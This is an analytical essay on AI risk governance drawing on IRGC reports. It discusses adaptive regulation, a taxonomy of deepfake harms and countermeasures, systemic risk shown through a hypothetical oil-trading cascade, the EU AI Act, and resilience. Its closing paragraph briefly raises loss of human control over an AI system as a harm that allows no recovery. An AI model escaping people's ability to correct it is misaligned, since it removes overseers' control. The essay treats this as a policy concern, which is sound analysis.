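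Adaptive governance assumes that people can recover from early mistakes and have time to learn from them, but neither is always true. Hans-Georg Eichler of the European Medicines Agency told the 2016 conference that regulators can generally recall a classic medicine but may be unable to recall some newer treatments. Similarly, a developer that publishes an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, cannot recall the copies that others have downloaded. IRGC had allowed for such cases in 2015 by telling organisations to identify "thresholds of irreversibility", after which intervention no longer works.

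In response to the objection, EPFL IRGC's 2018 report on decision-making algorithms favoured adaptation over a one-time decision such as a moratorium, but urged great care where damage might be irreversible. This is sensible advice for credit scoring, where a lender can correct its model and reconsider the people it refused. It is harder to follow for general-purpose AI, because regulators would have to know in advance which of its many uses could do permanent damage.

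The advice also assumes that regulators can keep pace with AI. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects, and the best agent did work at least as good as a professional's on 2.5 per cent of them. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, that its new model had scored 41.3 per cent on the same test. A regulator who reviewed the evidence annually could have found almost no effect on paid work one year and a large potential effect the next.

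More frequent reviews would help, but regulators can also decide some responses beforehand. The Dutch flood programme, which Pieter Bloemen presented at the 2016 conference, reviews its standards every 12 years, but its engineers start preparing long-term works as soon as measurements reach a predefined threshold. An AI regulator could likewise specify a test result that automatically triggers stricter rules for any model that reaches it.

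The OECD's *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024) treats agile regulation as only one of five elements, alongside guiding values, strategic intelligence (including foresight), stakeholder engagement and international cooperation. This supports IRGC's preference for adaptation over a single decision, but it also implies that promising to revise the rules later is not enough.

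### A grid for deepfakes

In September 2019, EPFL IRGC held a workshop on deepfakes, about two years after the first such videos appeared. Forgery is an old risk, but the brief that followed, Aengus Collins's *Forged Authenticity* (2019), argued that machine learning had made convincing fakes much cheaper and easier to produce. Many were made with a pair of competing models. One generates fakes, the other classifies samples as genuine or fake, and each is trained on the other's results until the second does no better than chance. To show how far costs had fallen, Collins estimated that a computer able to train a standard image model in a few hours cost about $120,000, while renting enough computing power to do it in eight minutes cost less than $50.

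The brief sorts the possible harms by type and by victim:

| Victim | Reputational harm | Financial harm | Manipulation of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Intimidation, abuse, defamation | Identity theft, scams, extortion | Attacks on politicians |
| Organisation | Brand damage, loss of trust | Stock-price manipulation, insurance fraud | Fabricated court evidence, media manipulation, attacks on political parties |

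Collins added a third level, society, without dividing it by type of harm. This level covers election manipulation, the deliberate stoking of panic or conflict, and damage to trust. Trust can suffer even when nobody makes a fake, because a dishonest politician can dismiss a genuine recording as a deepfake. Collins used an existing term for this, the "liar's dividend".

*Risk governance and the rise of deepfakes* (Collins and Ebrahimi, 2021), a follow-up that Florin reviewed, describes a 2019 fraud in which a caller used a synthetic voice to persuade a chief executive to transfer €220,000. On the grid, this was a financial harm to an organisation because the company lost the money, although the caller deceived one person with the kind of scam that Collins listed under individuals. To prevent such fraud, Collins had suggested that the phones of senior staff authenticate each other before anyone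 speaks, so that nobody has to rely on recognising a voice.

To set priorities, Collins asked how severe a harm is, how widely it spreads and how well the victim can withstand it. Collins ranked individuals near the top because a fake pornographic video can do severe and lasting damage to someone with few means of recovering. Society also ranked near the top because the harm to any one person may be too slight to provoke a response, yet governments have no simple way to restore lost trust. Organisations ranked lower because many already have fraud teams that could adapt, though a small firm without one may be as exposed as an individual.

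### Fifteen responses

Collins proposed 15 responses. Two concern risk management: assessing particular sectors in detail and recording incidents. Six are technical: detecting fakes, verifying where files come from, giving people control over images of themselves, checking a recording against other digital evidence, authenticating communications, and prompting users to think before they share. Five are legal: training lawyers and judges, clarifying existing law, passing new laws, adjusting penalties, and encouraging industry codes. The last two are public education and better governance of the internet as a whole.

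Collins expected in 2019 that continued research would keep detection ahead of all but the most advanced forgers. By 2021 Collins and Ebrahimi thought this contest could not be won beyond the short term, because forgers can train their software against each new detector. Researchers once spotted fakes by their unrealistic blinking, but forgers corrected it. In a competition that Facebook helped organise, the best of 35,000 detection programs was right only 65 per cent of the time.

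Collins and Ebrahimi warned that even a detector with 99.9 per cent accuracy would miss many deepfakes, since people upload 720,000 hours of video to YouTube each day. False alarms might be the bigger problem. If one hour in every 1,000 is fake, such a detector would miss less than one hour of fakes a day but wrongly flag about 720 hours of genuine video. Collins and Ebrahimi saw more promise in provenance, which means attaching a secure record of a file's origin and later changes. An honest publisher can then show that a video is genuine, but a video without a record may be genuine too.

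### Labels, elections and abuse since 2025

Collins listed election manipulation among the harms to society. In the American midterm elections of November 2026, campaigns and their allies used AI openly and on a large scale. Nieman Lab reported that month, in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads...*, that this spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 total, which implies only about $60,000 in 2024. The ratio therefore mainly shows how new the practice was.

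Not all of this was deception. According to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads...* (October 2026), the uses ranged from substitutes for stock footage to a fabricated monologue by a Texas Senate candidate. By 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos that campaigns had made at least partly with AI. More than 70 per cent did not disclose it. These figures show that many advertisers will not label AI content voluntarily, though not how many voters the videos misled.

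Collins thought compulsory labels were worth considering but would be hard to enforce against a skilled forger. The EU has since adopted them in Article 50 of the AI Act. Since August 2026, companies that supply AI generators have had to mark the output so that machines can detect it, with a few extra months for generators already on the market. Those who publish deepfakes professionally must disclose that the content is artificial, though the duty is lighter for obvious satire and fiction.

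Labels do little for the individuals whom Collins put near the top. A fake pornographic video humiliates the person it depicts even if every viewer knows it is fake, and the EU's duty to disclose does not cover people acting privately. The American Take It Down Act of 2025 deals with this harm more directly by making it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The law combines two of Collins's responses, new criminal law and a right to have images taken down.

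Lawmakers need evidence to judge whether such rules work. Collins wanted the police, insurers and others to record when a case involved a deepfake, and a central body in each country to collect the anonymised records, which regular reviews could then use. The AI Act, as passed in 2024, requires the European Commission to review, by August 2028 and every four years after that, which systems need transparency rules. Collins and Ebrahimi report that the number of deepfake videos grew more than tenfold between 2018 and 2020. If growth continued at that rate, which it may not, the number would rise a hundredfold in the four years between reviews.

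## Systemic risk and resilience

A regulator can examine the harms of a hiring program or a deepfake generator one product at a time, but other harms come from the connections between products that each work well on their own. IRGC called these systemic risks, and its main work on them is the *Guidelines for the Governance of Systemic Risks* (2018). EPFL's catalogue credits the guidelines to Florin and Anjali Nursimulu, who worked with her at EPFL. The acknowledgements name Benjamin Trump, a researcher with the US Army Corps of Engineers, as a third writer. Renn and Florin led the project, and more than 40 experts contributed.

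Most of the examples in IRGC's guidelines come from ecology, climate and finance. The few digital ones are cybersecurity, ride-hailing and automated cars. AI is not the guidelines' subject and appears only in passing, for instance as a tool for analysing connections, and in one sentence about the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that studies AI's dangers.

### Contagion, feedback and tipping points

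IRGC follows the sociologist Miguel Centeno and colleagues in defining systemic risk as the threat that single failures, accidents or disruptions pose to a whole system through contagion. Car accidents are a conventional risk, because they follow familiar patterns and one crash rarely causes the next. Banks pose a systemic risk, because the failure of one can bring down others. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Queen of England asked why nobody had foreseen it. The British Academy replied that people may have been right to see each individual risk as small, but "the risk to the system as a whole was vast".

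IRGC gives several reasons why people underestimate systemic risks. People expect a cause to lie close to its effect in time and place. Each actor is responsible for one part of the system, and nobody has the authority to act on all of it. Anyone who pays to make the system safer shares the benefit with others who pay nothing. People are also misled by experience, because a bad habit can keep producing good results until just before the system collapses.

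Feedback occurs when a system's output becomes part of its input. Negative feedback dampens a change, as when a shortage of bread raises its price and bakers respond by baking more. Positive feedback amplifies a change, as when people see a queue outside a bank and join it to withdraw their own money. A regime is a system's prevailing way of working, and a regime shift is a large, abrupt and lasting change from one regime to another. The tipping point is the threshold at which such a shift occurs.

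The guidelines illustrate this with a ball lying in one of two hollows. A hard enough push sends it over the ridge into the other, but the first hollow can also grow shallower over the years until a slight push is enough. The slow process is easier to miss because the ball barely moves while the hollow flattens. The Aral Sea in Central Asia began to shrink in the 1960s, after irrigation projects diverted its two main rivers to cotton and wheat fields. By 2007 it had shrunk to a tenth of its original size, leaving a salt desert whose dust carried pesticides. IRGC considers the change irreversible.

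Statistical changes can sometimes warn that a system is nearing a tipping point. Many systems then recover more slowly from small disturbances, so their measurements fluctuate more widely and correlate more strongly with recent ones. But these signs often appear only when it is too late to stop the shift, and some systems collapse without showing them. False alarms can also do harm if policymakers respond with measures that destabilise the system.

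The ride-hailing example is less convincing. IRGC describes how services such as Uber took business from taxi companies, with effects on parking and car repair, and calls this a systemic risk. But losing customers to a competitor is not a failure that spreads. If every disruptive innovation counts as a systemic risk, the term no longer distinguishes the cases that need special treatment.

### The seven steps

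IRGC asks an organisation to work through seven steps, in whatever order suits the case:

1. **Explore the system.** Staff map what the organisation depends on and decide where to draw the boundary, knowing that any boundary is artificial.
2. **Develop scenarios.** They work out how a failure could spread, including unlikely cases, without trying to calculate exact probabilities.
3. **Set goals and a tolerable level of risk.** This is a decision for the board.
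4. **Develop strategies with others.** The organisation may help the system to correct itself, intervene to prevent or adapt to a shift, or prepare for a crisis.
5. **Address unexpected barriers and sudden shifts.** Typical barriers are missing information and incentives to hide it. In an emergency the organisation can start here.
6. **Decide, test and implement.** Managers choose a strategy and, if they can, try it on a small scale first.
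7. **Monitor, learn and adapt.** They commit in advance to reviewing the strategy, as in planned adaptive regulation.

Much of this resembles IRGC's procedure for emerging risks. The main differences are that staff begin by modelling existing connections, instead of looking for faint signs of something new, and that they develop the strategy jointly with outsiders. A "navigator" coordinates the process but has no power to decide. IRGC concedes that leaders may still invest too little, perhaps because they expect to leave before the trouble comes.

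### An illustration: oil traders who share data

In a footnote to its 2018 report on algorithms, EPFL IRGC gave an example of how AI could create a systemic risk. If all oil-trading companies train their systems on the same data, they may all buy or sell the same assets at the same moment and disrupt the market. The report describes this example in only one sentence, and the details that follow are hypothetical.

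Suppose ten firms each use a learning system to trade oil, and each system sells by mistake on one trading day in 100. The market can absorb two firms selling by mistake on the same day, but not three. How often three or more do so depends on how many of the systems' errors come from shared data.

| Share of each system's errors that come from common data | How often three or more firms sell by mistake together |
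|---|---|
| None | About once in 35 years |
| One-tenth | About once in four years |
| All | Two or three times a year |

A regulator who tests each system separately finds that each has an error rate of 1 per cent. The tests are accurate, but the danger depends on whether the systems' errors coincide, which separate tests cannot reveal.

Positive feedback makes matters worse. Suppose that whenever the price drops by 1 per cent, each firm using the common data sells enough to push it down by a further 0.1 per cent. With five such firms, an initial fall of 1 per cent causes further falls of 0.5 per cent, 0.25 per cent, and so on. If g is the size of each round of selling relative to the one before, the total fall in per cent is 1 + g + g² + ..., which equals 1/(1 − g) when g is below 1. The total is therefore 2 per cent with five firms (g = 0.5), 5 per cent with eight and 10 per cent with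 nine. A tenth firm raises g to 1, even if its system is identical to the first firm's and passes the same test. Each round of selling is then as large as the last, so the price keeps falling until somebody stops trading.

The exchange where the firms trade is well placed to follow IRGC's steps, because its staff can see everyone's orders. They begin by asking where each firm gets its data and tracing the data to their origin, since two suppliers may resell the same satellite estimates of oil stocks. For the scenarios, they run copies of all ten systems together in a simulated market and feed them a false estimate. The guidelines recommend such simulations and mention the stress tests that show how banks would cope with shocks.

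The board then decides that a fall of 1 per cent must not grow beyond 5 per cent. By the arithmetic above, at most eight firms may rely on the common data. The exchange and the firms agree on a limit and on an automatic halt to trading when prices drop too fast. The halt is what IRGC calls a "firewall", a break that stops a failure from spreading across the whole network.

Some firms may refuse to reveal data they regard as trade secrets, but an independent auditor could compare it in confidence. If a crash has already begun, the exchange skips the earlier steps and halts trading at once. Otherwise, it tries the halt on one type of contract, then tracks how often the firms trade in the same direction and adjusts the limit.

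The hardest question is which firms should give up the common data. If those data are the best available, a firm that switches will trade less profitably, but all ten will benefit from a safer market. IRGC suggests rewarding those who add diversity to a system, but does not say who should pay. An exchange that demands too much may lose its customers to a rival, so a regulator would probably have to impose the limit on every exchange.

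IRGC's preface excludes "purely financial risks", although the guidelines use the 2008 crisis as an example. The oil case is not purely financial, since a price collapse would soon affect producers and their workers.

### What the EU means by systemic risk

The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently. Article 3, as passed in 2024, ties it to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The risk must also have a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model's developer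 to the businesses that build on it.

According to European Parliament Research, the EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risks but general-purpose models according to their capabilities. Developers of the most advanced models must address risks linked to cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and fundamental rights, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The EU's AI Office can now enforce these duties. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect.

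The ten trading systems would not count as a systemic risk under the Act because they are small, specialised programs. EU financial rules partly fill this gap, since they already require exchanges to be able to halt trading. No similar rule covers employers whose hiring programs learn from the same records and reject the same people everywhere. The Act's rules for high-risk systems will apply to each hiring program separately, and the regulator in the oil example missed the danger by taking the same approach.

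The Act deals better with a single model that is dangerous from release, for example because it can help a novice attack computer networks. IRGC's procedure, like the one for emerging risks, mainly protects the organisation that follows it, so it could miss such a danger to outsiders. The Act also gives regulators a number they can check, whereas a company can always argue that its connections to others are harmless. But that number measures the computation used to train a model, not how many businesses depend on it.

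The two meanings of systemic risk overlap when many companies build on one advanced model. A flaw in that model reaches all of them. This counts as contagion under IRGC's definition and as spread along the value chain under the Act's. Even then, the developer with the legal duty may not know how its customers' products interact.

Guidance on the Act concentrates on what happens inside each developer. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets one commitment in the voluntary code that developers can follow to comply with the Act. Under that commitment, a developer divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It also gives the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promotes a healthy risk culture. IRGC likewise wanted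 someone in each organisation to "own" systemic risks. Assigning responsibility makes it harder for a company to ignore a danger it can see, but it would not have helped the oil market, where ten firms could together crash the price even if each had assigned every responsibility perfectly.

### Resilience and risk management

Because nobody can foresee every way a connected system might fail, IRGC relied heavily on resilience. The guidelines define this as a system's ability to plan and prepare for threats, absorb them, recover from them and adapt afterwards. IRGC also invited specialists to write for two resource guides on the subject. Florin edited the 2016 guide with Igor Linkov of the US Army Corps of Engineers, and the 2018 one with Trump and Linkov.

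Risk management involves assessing how likely and how severe a hazard is and finding ways to reduce it, whereas resilience starts from the functions a system must maintain whatever the hazard. For example, a hospital manager concerned with risk finds out how often the river floods and moves the generators upstairs. A manager concerned with resilience works out how to keep the ventilators running if the power fails for any reason, including one nobody has thought of.

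The guidelines describe how the retailer Walmart coped with Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Its emergency unit normally had six to ten staff but could expand to 60, and head office let local managers act without permission. One manager who could not reach any superiors drove a bulldozer through a ruined store to recover undamaged goods for residents. Walmart shipped 2,500 truckloads of merchandise in three weeks. Such readiness is usually inefficient, because spare capacity stands idle in normal times. IRGC presents Walmart as proof that a company can be both efficient and resilient, but one well-run retailer does not show that most organisations can avoid the trade-off.

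Resilience is also hard to measure before a shock. Even afterwards, how resilient a system looks depends on what people need from it. Suppose a cyberattack cuts one hospital network to 60 per cent of its capacity for ten days and another to 20 per cent for two days. The first loses four days' worth of capacity and the second only 1.6, so the second looks more resilient. But if a hospital needs 30 per cent of its network to keep the emergency department open, the first is safer because it stays above that level.

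IRGC calls risk analysis and resilience analysis complementary and sees an "obvious need for integration" between them, in a passage to which Linkov contributed. In the same year, Linkov, Trump and Jeffrey Keisler published a letter in *Nature* titled "Risk and resilience must be independently managed". Linkov and Trump, who helped with the guidelines, thus seem to have argued for both integration and independence.

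The positions are compatible if knowledge is integrated but budgets and targets stay independent. The hospital's two managers should share what they know about floods. But if they also share a budget, preparing for the likely flood may use up all the money, because its cost is easy to estimate, and leave nothing for the unknown emergency. A separate budget protects preparations that no forecast can justify. If the managers work completely separately, however, each may assume the other has dealt with a problem.

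In the guidelines, David Bresch of ETH Zurich describes a case study of storm surges in Samoa that shows how prevention and recovery can fit together. The expected annual loss would rise from $25 million to $77 million by 2030, and cost-effective protection could avert 44 per cent of that. For a once-in-250-years storm, insurance costing $7 million a year could cover the loss beyond what the country could bear. Further protection would cost $23 million and cover only 49 per cent of that excess. Samoa would therefore do best to combine cost-effective protection with insurance for the remaining losses.

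### Harms that allow no recovery

Calculations like Bresch's work for losses that money can repair, such as houses in Samoa that insurance can pay to rebuild, but not for deaths by drowning. A policy based on resilience has the same limit.

Resilience could also become an excuse. A company that could prevent a harm may prefer to talk about how well society can adapt to it, because the burden then falls on society. Such a company could quote IRGC's guidelines, which describe collapses in complex systems as largely inevitable and call resilient structures "the best and often only way to cope" with the risks.

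The guidelines themselves include a good counterexample, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, with industry taking part in the plan. Governments acted on early warnings instead of waiting to see how well people could adapt to losing the ozone layer. IRGC also lists prevention among its strategies, so the problem is more its emphasis than its method.

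IRGC points out that higher dykes make people feel safe enough to build behind them, which raises the losses if a dyke breaks. This is a reason to prepare for failure even where prevention seems to work, while still trying to prevent the harm.

A system can also recover even when the people in it do not. For example, a taxi industry may adapt to ride-hailing even though many drivers never find comparable work. IRGC acknowledges that transitions create losers and wants others to support them, but measuring resilience only at the system level will not show whether they receive that support.

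Resilience deserves more weight in AI policy for some harms than for others. An oil exchange can halt trading, correct the data and reopen the next morning, so a good recovery plan may justify tolerating an occasional crash. That reasoning does not extend to loss of human control, one of the risks that developers must address under the AI Act, because recovery would require people to correct a system they could no longer control.
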